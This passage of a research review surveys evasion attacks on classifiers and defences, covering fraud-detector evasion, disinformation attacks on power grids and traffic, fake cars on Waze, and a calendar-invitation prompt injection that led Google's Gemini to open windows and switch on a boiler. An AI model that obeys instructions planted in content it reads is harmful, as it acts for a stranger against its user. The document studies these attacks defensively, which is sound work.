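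An exact solution is infeasible because a network of 21 million accounts has about 227 trillion possible ties. Wang and Gong therefore consider only ties that involve the accounts to be hidden. They also let each yes-or-no choice take a fractional value during the search, then round it at the end. The search alternates between updating the ties and updating the suspicion scores.

The attack was tested on four networks, with 100 accounts to hide and at most 20 changed ties for each. The detector caught all 100 before the attack. The table shows the share it missed afterwards, when the attacker hid randomly chosen fraudulent accounts. With unequal costs, a tie between two fraudulent accounts costs 1, a tie to one of 100 hijacked genuine accounts costs 10, and a tie to any other genuine account costs 100.

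| Network (accounts, average ties) | Random changes | Cut ties to fraudulent accounts, then add random genuine ones | Optimised, equal costs | Optimised, unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (4,039; 44) | 4% | 39% | 78% | 60% |
| Enron email (33,696; 11) | 6% | 67% | 100% | 89% |
| Epinions reviews (75,877; 21) | 3% | 73% | 98% | 92% |
| Twitter (21.3 million; 25) | 2% | 40% | 85% | 82% |

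The attacks were least effective on the Facebook network, probably because 20 changes matter less to an account with 44 ties than to one with 11. The simple method in the third column did well without any optimisation, but it may need up to 20 ties with randomly chosen genuine users, who would have to accept them.

The optimised attack still partly faces this difficulty. On Epinions, where a tie means that two reviewers trust each other, the attack with unequal costs added 1,971 ties at a total cost of 30,010. To reach that total, at least 115 of the ties must have been with genuine reviewers whose accounts the attacker had not hijacked. Each such tie simply adds 100 units to the total in the optimisation, but a real attacker has to persuade the reviewer to form it. Wang and Gong say that their cost values only distinguish easy changes from hard ones, so the totals cannot be converted into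 money or working hours.

The attacker does not need to know the detector exactly. On Epinions, the miss rate was still 88% when the attacker assumed a value of *w* fifty times too large. Knowing only a fifth of the genuine users and the ties between them worked almost as well as knowing the whole network, and an attacker might collect that much with a web crawler.

The changes also transferred to other detectors. On the Facebook network, with equal costs and a connected group of accounts to hide, three other collective methods missed 92% or 93% of those accounts. A graph convolutional network, a neural network that combines each account's features with those of its neighbours, missed 54%. Nettack, an attack designed for that network, raised its miss rate to 64% but took nine hours instead of ten seconds. Against the method that Wang and Gong had attacked, Nettack caused a miss rate of only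 22%.

An operator might notice that, as a side effect, more genuine accounts are wrongly classified as fraudulent. The share rose from 0% to 10% on Epinions and from 1% to between 9% and 11% on Facebook. Wang and Gong call this increase slight, but misclassifying one in ten genuine users would bring many complaints. The attack by Dalvi and colleagues on a spam filter produced no such warning sign.

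### Language models as account holders and as detectors

TREPAT altered single texts, so its relevance to accounts run entirely by a language model is an inference. Of the features that Concone and colleagues list, a language model should most affect those that compare an account's posts with each other, because it can word the same message differently every time. It would not by itself reduce the number of links, since a spammer still has to deliver them. Posting times depend on the scheduling software, which could vary them without a language model.

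A language model might be more useful for forming ties. If an account can hold a convincing conversation, more strangers may accept its requests, and the effort of forming such a tie, which Wang and Gong set at 100, might fall sharply. The attacker could also have the accounts befriend each other, as ordinary Sybil accounts do, but this does not provide the links to trusted users that lower a suspicion score. Testing whether convincing conversation helps would require measuring how many real people accept the requests, which experiments on stored networks cannot do.

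Platforms can also use language models as detectors, but larger models can be easier to evade. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* found that classifiers built on newer, large language models were usually more vulnerable than their predecessors. The more accurate of Lowd and Meek's spam filters was also easier to evade once the attacker could test words.

*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* tested two smaller language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets of toxic and harmless text, and then tested Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. Vulnerability to adversarial text varied substantially with the group the text was about, across 20 groups in one dataset and 13 in the other. A platform that reports a single error rate could therefore protect some groups much less well than others, and someone attacking those groups would need less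 effort to evade its filter.

### Whether the benchmarks contain real bots

All these error rates depend on someone's judgment of which accounts are fraudulent. Concone and colleagues used a public dataset because it lets other researchers repeat the experiment and compare methods on equal terms. But such datasets may consist of the bots that were easiest to find, or bots that no longer exist.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) argues that bot detection always lags behind the bots, because developers change their accounts to escape detection and researchers design a new detector only after collecting evidence of the change. A labelled dataset contains bots from only one stage of this process, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will catch later bots. *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2021) reviews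 work that tries to anticipate such changes by using adversarial examples to build stronger detectors of bots and false news, though these examples are still the researchers' guesses about what bot developers will do.

The labels are also uncertain. In the Twitter network, Wang and Gong counted 145,183 suspended accounts as fraudulent and about 2.6 million active ones as genuine. Twitter suspended the accounts that it or its users had noticed, so a bot that nobody had noticed would be labeled genuine, and a detector that flagged it would be charged with a false positive.

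For their three smaller networks, Wang and Gong created artificial fraudulent accounts by copying all the genuine users and their ties, then added 10,000 random ties between the copies and the originals. Each fraudulent account therefore has an average of about 0.1 to 2.5 ties to genuine users, depending on the network. The Twitter data contain 18 million ties between suspended accounts and genuine users, or about 124 per suspended account. The copied accounts are far more isolated from genuine users than the suspended ones, which should make them easier to detect before an attack and may affect how many changes they need to escape detection.

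The dataset for AdverSPAM began with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 spammers. To balance the classes, Concone and colleagues used software to create spammers by blending the features of existing ones, so nine in ten spammers were artificial. They split the data into attacker, defender and test sets only after this step, so all three could contain blends of the same original accounts. This probably made the attacker's surrogate model unusually similar to its targets.

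Balancing the data also makes the detector look better than it is, because false alarms make up a larger share of flagged accounts when spammers are rare. A detector that catches 90% of spammers and wrongly flags 10% of genuine users would be right about 90% of the accounts it flags in the balanced data, but fewer than half at the original ratio of ten genuine users to one spammer.

These objections weaken some claims more than others. An attack that hides known fraudulent accounts shows that the detector can be evaded, even if the accounts are old or untypical. But without independent evidence about the bots that nobody caught, none of these datasets can establish what share of bots a detector catches on a live platform.

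### Evasion to protect privacy

Users can turn the same methods against classifiers that profile them. Wang and Gong list attribute inference among the uses of graph-based classification. Attribute inference uses a person's behaviour and the people they know to predict something they have not disclosed, such as their political views. Someone who alters their public data to make this prediction fail is carrying out an evasion attack to protect their own privacy. AttriGuard, a 2018 method by Jia and Gong that Wang and Gong cite, defends users in this way.

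Private users have some advantages over spammers because they have no malicious purpose to preserve and can change or hide much of their own profiles. But they also want their profiles to remain useful to their friends, which limits how much false information they can add. Social ties are harder to change than profile details. A Sybil operator can delete a link between two fake accounts and lose almost nothing, while a person who wants to stop a classifier from making inferences from a friendship may have to hide or end it. Hiding it on one side is not enough if the friend's own list is public.

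## How a false message can become a physical effect

A false message that gets past a platform's filter affects a machine only when a person or program acts on it. People might believe it and change how they use electricity or roads. A navigation service might add it to its map, or a software assistant might carry out an instruction hidden in it. Researchers who study people's reactions usually assume the message has already arrived, so any estimate of the whole chain, from evading a filter to damaging a machine, has to combine results from separate studies.

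### A fake discount on London's electricity

If a power line carries too much current, a relay disconnects it and the homes it supplies lose power. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) simulates an attacker who causes such overloads without touching the grid's equipment or software. The attacker sends people a fake offer of cheap electricity during peak demand, and everyone who accepts it charges their electric car or runs their appliances at the same time.

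Detailed data on London's local grid are not public, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They assumed that power lines follow the roads, connected every building to one of nine substations and treated every building as a home. Each line could carry 10% more than its normal peak. The lines branch like a tree, so when one disconnects, everything beyond it loses power.

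The damage depends on the follow-through rate, the share of people who do what the message asks. In one case, 35.4% of consumers lost power when the follow-through rate was 17% and electric-car adoption was 20%. That figure fell to 5.9% when the lines had 15% spare capacity instead of 10%, and to 1.4% when they had 20% spare capacity.

Each electric car adds demand that its owner can move to another hour, which helps the attacker, but the simulation also strengthens the lines to carry the cars' normal load. More cars made the grid more vulnerable until adoption reached 20%, and less vulnerable after that. Much therefore depends on whether line upgrades keep pace with adoption. In a scenario for 2025 with no upgrades since 2020, a follow-through rate of 5% brought down the whole grid. When the lines were already strong enough for the cars expected in 2030, fewer than 20% of residents lost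 power even if everyone followed the message.

To estimate how many people would respond, the researchers surveyed 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a text message offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 p.m. They rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and how likely they were to forward the message. Because people may overstate such intentions, the researchers converted each rating *x* into a probability in three ways:

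*p* = (*x*/10)ⁿ, with *n* = 1, 2 or 3.

A rating of 5 thus became 50%, 25% or 12.5%. The message then spread through simulated social networks of a million people. The attacker reached 10%, 20% or 30% of them directly, and each recipient considered forwarding it to one, two or three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding because an earlier study of a billion sharing events found that the vast majority go no further. The final follow-through rate ranged from 3.2% to 26.8%.

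With 30% of people targeted and electric-car adoption at 15%, estimated follow-through ranged from 9.4% to 26.8%, and the resulting blackout from 5.6% of residents to all of them. That range is too wide to predict the damage. Nobody observed anyone plugging in a car because of the message, and the three conversion formulas are guesses about the gap between what people say they will do and what they do. Even the formula that gives the lowest figure could overestimate follow-through. Raman and colleagues considered a field experiment but saw no good way to run one, because researchers can't record clicks on a message without a link.

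The assumption about the grid matters at least as much. A line with only 10% spare capacity is heavily loaded, and outsiders do not know how many of London's lines have so little. The simulation also leaves out any response by the power company. Raman and colleagues argue that extra generation would not help, because it is the lines that fail, and that a company forced to cut off some customers would usually choose homes first. Television warnings might help if the attacker sent the message hours ahead, but an attacker who could reach enough people directly could wait until a few minutes before the peak.

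The simulation contains no message filter either. The offer arrives as a text, so the classifier that should stop it is the phone company's spam filter, or a platform's message filter once people repost it. Spam classifiers often rely on links, but this message doesn't need one. In the simulations, leaving out the link also raised follow-through, by 3.4% to 9.8% depending on the model.

A filter could be useful without catching every message. Cutting follow-through by about two-thirds, from 26.8% to 9.4%, would reduce the share of residents who lose power in the 15% scenario from 100% to 5.6%. This is an inference from the grid model, and it assumes that the attacker does not respond by sending more messages. A filter should easily spot hundreds of thousands of identical texts, but an attacker could use a language model to word each one differently.

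### False road closures and a sudden drop in demand

The same five researchers applied the approach to road traffic in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021). They showed 3,301 people a text message from an unknown sender about an accident, and 89% rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more out of 10. Of 1,000 people shown a picture of a "road closed" sign, 97% gave a rating of 6 or more. A text about a large one-day sale was less persuasive, with 50% rating their likelihood of going to the shop at 6 or more.

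The phone company's spam filter should have stopped the two texts, but the study did not test a spam filter. A fake road sign reaches drivers without passing through any classifier.

The simulation covered more than five million car journeys in Chicago on one day. The attacker could falsely report ten stretches of road as blocked, each in one direction. Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the most damaging set of roads is NP-complete, so their attacker used a heuristic. It repeatedly picked the stretch that lies on the largest number of shortest paths not already affected, which requires only a street map and no knowledge of the day's traffic.

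When half of the drivers avoided the ten roads, 9.28% of all drivers lost time and 7.33% saved time. With ten randomly chosen roads, 5.49% lost time and 5.57% saved it. Some drivers save time because removing a road can improve traffic flow, an effect called Braess's paradox. Delays of at least an hour were rare, affecting about 1,100 journeys at a follow-through rate of 25% and about 29,300 at 75%, which is under 0.6% of the total. The traffic attack therefore looks much less dangerous than the London one, where a small extra load can disconnect a line and everything beyond it.

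The traffic model has its own weaknesses. Its drivers take the shortest route by distance and keep to it, whereas many real drivers use apps that find the fastest route and update it on the way. False reports in the model also last for 24 hours, though somebody would probably notice sooner that the road was open. Waniek and colleagues suggest asking people near a reported incident to confirm it. At the time, Waze was the only commonly used navigation app that offered this, and about 11% of users in the United States had it.

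A grid can also fail because demand falls too quickly. Generators spin at a speed that sets the frequency of the current, normally 50 Hz in much of the world. Zhu, Xun and colleagues (2021), in *Social Collective Attack Model and Procedures for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a model in which any mismatch between generation *P*_G and demand *P*_L changes that speed:

½*I*ω(*t*)² = ½*I*ω(*t* − d*T*)² + (*P*_G − *P*_L) d*T*.

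Here ω is the speed of rotation, *I* measures how hard the generators are to speed up or slow down, and d*T* is a time step of one second. If people suddenly stop using power, the surplus speeds up the generators. The model disconnects them if the frequency is off by more than 0.2 Hz for over 20 seconds in a minute.

The attacker spreads a false notice telling people to stop using power at 8 p.m. Each of 10,000 simulated users can be a believer, a fact-checker who tells friends that the notice is false, or undecided. Believers cut their demand by 80%. When the notice had a credibility of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, total demand fell from 2,400 to 1,445 megawatts and the generators disconnected. At a credibility of 0.2, demand hardly changed and the generators stayed connected.

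Zhu and colleagues chose these credibility values without surveying anyone, and their result requires many people to believe the message. If each believer cuts demand by 80%, believers must account for about half of all demand for the total to fall by 955 megawatts. The model reached its tipping point when demand fell to between 1,600 and 1,700 megawatts, which requires believers to account for 36% to 42% of demand. The highest follow-through rate in the London study, 26.8%, would reduce demand only to about 1,885 megawatts, which is probably not low enough to disconnect the generators. The comparison is rough because people may take an official-looking notice more seriously than a discount.

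A second version of the attack first spreads false low prices, which raise demand to 3,000 megawatts, and then sends the notice. This combination disconnected the generators at a credibility of 0.5, where the notice alone sometimes failed, but it assumes that everyone eventually believes the false prices. The population is also unrealistic. If 10,000 users share 2,400 megawatts, each uses an average of 240 kilowatts, far more than a home, so each simulated user must represent many households that all react the same way. The fact-checkers partly act as a message filter, but the simulation has no classifier that could remove the notice or limit its reach.

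### Virtual cars on a real map

A driver who would ignore a text from a stranger may still take a detour that a navigation app recommends. Services such as Waze and Google Maps estimate traffic from the positions that phones send them, and Waze also lets users report accidents and closures. An attacker who sends made-up positions may therefore reroute drivers without having to persuade anyone. A Sybil detector, a classifier that distinguishes phones in real cars from software imitating them, is meant to stop this attack.

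Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested such virtual cars on the live Waze service. They ran the tests on nearly empty roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near. On an empty road, one slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam.

On a busy road, real cars would contradict the false reports. To find out how Waze settled such conflicts, the researchers sent groups of slow and fast virtual cars past the same spot. The speed on the map fitted the formula

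*S* = (*S*₁*N*₁ + *S*ₐ*N*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂),

where *N*₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and *S*₁ their speed, *N*₂ is the number in the smaller group, and *S*ₐ is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three real cars report 30 mph and one virtual car reports 10. A plain average would be 25 mph, but the formula gives 28.75, so a lone false report has little effect. With three virtual cars and one real one, the average would be 15 mph and the formula gives 11.25. Favouring the majority protects the map only as long as most of the reports are real.

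An attacker could get a majority with a single server. Wang and colleagues used one to run 1,000 virtual cars, which they sent slowly along a secluded highway in Texas. A false jam appeared on the Waze map after five minutes and stayed for the whole hour of the test. Fake accidents and roadworks also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes after Waze showed them, though fake jams did not. Waze rerouted a test user around a false jam, but the researchers took care not to affect real drivers, so the effect on actual traffic is an inference.

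In the proposed defence, nearby phones confirm each other's presence over short-range Wi-Fi. In driving tests, this worked 98% of the time when two cars were less than 80 metres apart. Each confirmed meeting becomes a tie in a graph, and trust spreads along the ties from a few known locations, much as suspicion spreads between accounts in a platform's fraud detector. A virtual car cannot meet a real one, so its ties lead only to other virtual cars and to phones that the attacker physically carries.

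The detector was tested only in simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 virtual cars. The test measured how often it ranked a random virtual car as less trustworthy than a random real user, where 50% is no better than chance. When all the virtual cars connected to real users through one phone, the detector was right more than 98% of the time. To reduce this to 50%, the attacker needed at least 500 phones on the road. But the simulated attacker met real users at random, and one who sought out the most trusted users, as in Wang and Gong's attack on social networks, might need fewer phones.

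Wang and colleagues had also shown that Waze users could be tracked. In April 2016, Waze changed its app to report a user's position only while they were driving and to hide the start and end of each trip. This made tracking harder but did not address false traffic.

Later research has found other ways to feed false information to navigation services. *PRADA* (2024) considers attackers who send fake trip requests. A service that uses expected demand to recommend routes would then steer real drivers around nonexistent traffic. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) showed that equipment costing less than $50 could make a phone report a false position to apps, including Google Maps. Its countermeasure compares satellite positioning with Wi-Fi, mobile networks and the phone's motion sensors, and improved detection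 accuracy by up to 62% over earlier methods. The comparison works only if the attacker leaves at least some of these signals alone. A virtual car has no real signals, and its operator could make up readings that all agree. The countermeasure therefore probably protects a phone's owner better than it protects the map.

Connected cars broadcast their positions directly to each other, and one car can send messages under many false identities to make its neighbours register a false traffic jam. Two detectors from 2026 address this attack. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (Khan, Utsho and Jahan, 2026) compares the vehicles' satellite-positioning tracks and picks out the false ones by clustering, which needs no labelled examples. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) uses a graph neural network against attackers who can forge any position, speed or acceleration,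 including some who replay old data. Because this recent work concerns other attacks or other networks, it is still unclear whether a thousand virtual cars could make a current navigation map show a false jam.

### Instructions in a calendar invitation

An assistant built on a large language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any emails or documents it looks up as one sequence of text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the instructions from the material it is supposed to work on. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that the assistant will read. If the assistant can operate equipment, that content can cause a physical action even if the user doesn't believe it or never sees it.

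In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this with Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts and devices. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the titles, and later in the conversation it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation, but no surrogate model, gradients or special equipment.

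Gemini had a safeguard that should have made this difficult. It divided its work among several agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only a coordinating model could start them, so the calendar agent could not operate the windows itself. But the coordinating model read the calendar agent's output, including the attacker's instructions, and called the home agent.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) compares such attacks to malware that works in stages. In a related demonstration, Gemini streamed video of the user. According to the paper, the invitation gave the attacker a way in, and the instructions got the model to take on a new role with more power. The invitation stays in the calendar, so the attack can happen again whenever the assistant retrieves it, though this is not guaranteed.

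Evasion makes a classifier give the wrong label. In prompt injection, an assistant that opens a window may have read the invitation correctly but wrongly let a stranger's text decide what it does. The assistant's action can be written *A*(*u*, *d*), where *u* is the user's request and *d* is the content the assistant looks up. When the user asks about the week's events, *d* should affect the answer, but the action should be "read the calendar" whatever *d* contains. The attacker looks for a *d* that makes the action "open the window". This *d* does not have to resemble an original input, so no limit on the size of the perturbation applies. A model that understood text better would not necessarily be safer, since it might also follow the attacker's instructions more reliably.

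If a classifier screens the content first, the attacker must also evade the classifier. The attacker needs a *d* that scores below the classifier's threshold and still makes the assistant open the window.

Google added such a classifier after Nassi and colleagues reported their findings in February 2025. In a statement that June, it called the techniques "theoretical" but said it had made fixing them a high priority. By then it was asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and using content classifiers to detect prompt injections. Google said extensive internal testing had validated these measures. According to Nassi and colleagues, such protections were either ineffective or not yet in place during their experiments. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack worked on a live product, but not how well a classifier would have stopped it.

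The researchers rated the risk of the window attack as critical and that of the boiler and light attacks as high. Without repeating the attacks, they estimated that their recommended safeguards, which partly overlap with Google's, would reduce these ratings to medium and low. To rate an attack's likelihood, they gave it 0 to 3 points on each of six factors, such as the skill and time it takes, and averaged the points. With the safeguards, the average is about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If the attack required the skills of a computing graduate instead of doctoral-level skills in AI, the average would be 1.33, and the window attack would be rated a high risk.

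False messages can also deceive the user who is asked to confirm an action. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn that faked audio or video could persuade a human supervisor to approve something unsafe. Their survey covers agents that read sensors and operate equipment in settings such as power grids, factories and vehicles. Many agents connect to their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, and text in a tool's description or output can mislead them just as the title of an invitation misled Gemini. A compromised agent might also use a second agent to reach equipment that the first cannot access itself.

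The survey's case study of smart-grid defences is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could achieve in a working plant than the Gemini tests are for a home. Its clearest finding for industrial systems is that one defence is too slow for the control loop of a relay that protects a power line. Mains electricity leaves a faint hum in audio and video recordings, and the defence uses small changes in the hum's frequency to help show whether a recording is genuine. This check needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while the relay may have to complete a cycle in 4 milliseconds. The check could still help to verify an operator's spoken command before an agent carries it out.

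## Defences that change the model

An operator who must accept input from strangers can still try to make the classifier harder to evade. Wang and colleagues group such defences by where they act between a model's inputs and its outputs. Developers can train the model on attacks, average its predictions over random noise, combine several models' predictions by vote, clean the input, or add a second model to detect tampering. Many of these defences have impressive published results, but often against attackers who did not know about the defence.

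### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that give the smallest average loss *L* on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *F* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training input, *y* is its correct label, and *F* is the set of feasible changes to *x*. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

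For a linear detector whose features can each change by up to ε, the result derived earlier gives the inner maximum exactly, so this kind of training favours a large margin relative to the total weight. For a large neural network, the exact maximum usually can't be computed, so developers use an attack algorithm to search for a bad δ. The model then learns to resist the changes that this algorithm finds, which may not be the worst ones in *F*.

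Searching the real feasible set can also be very slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed a method that edits Windows malware while keeping it working. It took 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent on the features alone. At that speed, altering 100,000 programs one after another would take about 52 days. They therefore tested whether developers could train instead on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate.

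For tweets labelled as offensive or not offensive, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms. The table shows the share of tweets that each model classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered tweets | Altered by TextFooler | Altered by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| With misspelled tweets | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
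| With TextFooler's tweets | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |

Training on TextFooler's output also protected against PWWS, another attack that substitutes synonyms, so the model had learned something about synonyms in general. However, its accuracy on unaltered tweets fell by 2.6 percentage points, and it still misclassified more than half of the altered ones. Training on misspellings gave much weaker protection, and generating four times as many did not make it as effective as training on synonyms.

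Network traffic gave a different result. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested detectors for three botnets against FENCE, an attack that keeps related traffic features consistent. For one of them, Neris, an ordinary detector caught none of the altered traffic. A detector trained on FENCE's examples caught all of it, and so did one trained on examples from projected gradient descent, which ignored the constraints. The two attacks had moved the traffic features in nearly the same direction, which may explain why training on either worked. In the malware tests, the examples that ignored the constraints moved the features in other directions and did not protect the classifier.

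Training with FENCE reduced the ordinary performance of some botnet detectors more than others. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this performance as the chance that a detector ranks a random botnet connection as more suspicious than a random normal one, where guessing gives 50%. It fell from 97.5% to 96.6% for Neris, but from 80.0% to 71.9% for another botnet, Virut. A third detector scored 59.6% after training, yet it too caught all the altered traffic. A detector that called every connection hostile would also catch all of it, so resistance to attack is hard to judge without the error rate on normal traffic.

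### Attacks missing from the training data

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) concludes that adversarial training on text protects mostly against the attacks used in training. Tests can easily miss this limit. *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports 95.3% accuracy on ordinary traffic and 94.5% on traffic altered with the fast gradient sign method, but that method takes a single step, and other attacks can do much more damage. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a decision tree had a recall of 78% both on unaltered traffic and on traffic altered by the fast gradient sign method, but 63% on traffic altered by a generative network. That paper trains a detector on one kind of attack and tests it on the other, which is a better check, though two attacks are still very few.

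Testing a defence only against a single-step attack can be misleading. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on examples from the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. It classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack but none under projected gradient descent, which takes multiple steps. Compared with ordinary training, training on projected gradient descent examples raised accuracy under that attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

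Developers also have to decide how many adversarial examples to include in training. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a systematic review, lists a study in which retraining raised accuracy by 6%, but the model overfitted once more than 65% of its samples were adversarial. On social platforms, an attacker can target fake-news detectors that also read users' comments by adding misleading comments, without altering the news item. In *CogniDir* (2025), adversarial training reduced the average success rate of these attacks by 45%, to 0.116, but this does not show how the detector would cope with a kind of comment absent from its training.

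### A proof within a radius

Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's answer, so it doesn't depend on choosing which attack to test. One widely used method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The software makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, classifies all the copies, and returns the most common answer.

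A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one, so the probability of each answer can change only by a limited amount. If the most common answer has probability *p*₁ and the next has probability *p*₂, the final answer stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

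More noise gives a larger radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually don't, because noisier copies are harder to classify. The software also estimates the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in one of these images, changes each value by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

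The radius is a straight-line distance, so it defines a ball in feature space, and an attacker's feasible set rarely has that shape. In the earlier example with a cable and its two branches, raising two meters by 9 amperes each passed the residual test, while raising only one of them did not. The change to both meters has a length of √(9² + 9²), or 12.7 amperes, and the change to one meter has a length of 9. A certificate with a radius of 10 amperes would therefore cover the change that the operator can already detect but not the one that passes the residual test.

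Smoothing suits text even less well. If a spam filter records each word as 1 or 0, adding a single word moves the message a distance of 1, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover any change the spammer can make. For traffic, the radius can also cover too much, since many of the inputs inside it may be impossible. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) used a botnet dataset with 360 linear constraints between features, and a set of phishing links with 14. Smoothing also protects against inputs that violate these constraints, which lowers accuracy without adding protection against an attacker who has to send real traffic.

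A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will not change. If the classifier already accepts a hostile message, the certificate guarantees that it will keep accepting it.

### Models that vote

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, in the hope that an input made to fool one will not fool the rest. Suppose an altered reading has a 30% chance of fooling each of ten models. It will fool most of them only about 5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same errors. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so the designer's main task is to make the models differ.

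Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, used a changing set of neural networks to detect stealthy false data. They copied one network ten times, changed each copy's weights at random by up to 10%, and retrained the copies on false data of different sizes. They also gave some copies adversarial training. The ten networks decide by majority vote, and the operator regularly replaces them so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date.

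In simulations of a 14-bus grid, with six of the ten networks adversarially trained, the ensemble detected 94.2% of attacks designed to fool the original network. Adversarially training more than six added little benefit. Preparing the ensemble took 3,832 seconds, but checking a set of readings took about a ten-thousandth of a second. An earlier ensemble method detected between 72% and 92% of the attacks on grids of three sizes, and a method that randomly varies a network's parameters detected between 80% and 92%.

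Chen and colleagues then combined their ensemble with small changes to the reactance of some power lines (how strongly a line opposes alternating current). These changes alter the equations that link the readings, so an attacker using the old equations leaves traces. The combination raised detection above 99% with only one adversarially trained network in the ensemble, and it increased the cost of generating power by 0.1%. The same line changes without the ensemble detected at most 9% of the attacks.

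*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* warns that current ways of combining voting ensembles with adversarial training can reduce a classifier's accuracy.

### Cleaning the input

A defender can also try to undo the attacker's changes before the classifier receives the input. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a spelling and grammar checker over texts that had fooled a classifier. The checker removed 87.4% of the successful examples from DeepWordBug but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler, which uses correctly spelled synonyms. Cleaning works much better against attacks that leave errors honest senders seldom make than against attacks that produce ordinary input.

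Leaving unreachable blocks out of a program's control-flow graph removes padding at the end of the file, although it does not remove added code that the program could reach but never runs.

### Training on the least vulnerable cases

Another defence changes which normal data an anomaly detector learns from. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) studies an insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, a neural network predicts future levels, and an app recommends a dose for the patient to approve. An attacker who falsifies the readings over Bluetooth can make the network predict high glucose and so cause an overdose. An anomaly detector checks the readings before the network receives them.

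The researchers simulated attacks on 12 patients and calculated a risk at each moment,

*R* = *S* (*y* − *y*′)²,

where *y* is the normal prediction, *y*′ is the prediction under attack, and *S* reflects how dangerous the error is. Changing a prediction from 90 to 210 milligrams per decilitre, for instance, turns a normal level into a high one. *S* is then 32, and the risk is 32 × 120², or 460,800. Turning a low level into a high one has an *S* of 64, because a patient with low glucose is in more danger from extra insulin. The researchers chose these values themselves, without medical specialists.

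They grouped the patients by how their risk varied over time, which separated three less vulnerable patients from the other nine, and then trained detectors on only those three patients' data. Compared with training on all twelve, recall rose in relative terms by 27.5% for a nearest-neighbour detector and by 16.8% for a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. Precision fell by 5% for the nearest-neighbour detector and rose by 7.5% for the support vector machine. A neural-network detector caught every attack whether it was trained on all the patients or only those three. Training on three randomly chosen patients gave lower recall, so the improvement did not come simply from using less data.

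The less vulnerable patients tended to have normal glucose more of the time. A detector trained on them learns a narrower range of normal readings, so a falsified high reading stands out. It could also raise more false alarms for someone whose glucose is often high for medical reasons, and an average precision can hide this. A water company that trained its detector only on districts with steady demand might similarly get false alarms in summer from districts where demand varies. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one attack algorithm on one small dataset and that they do not update their risk groups as patients change.

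### Detectors of adversarial inputs

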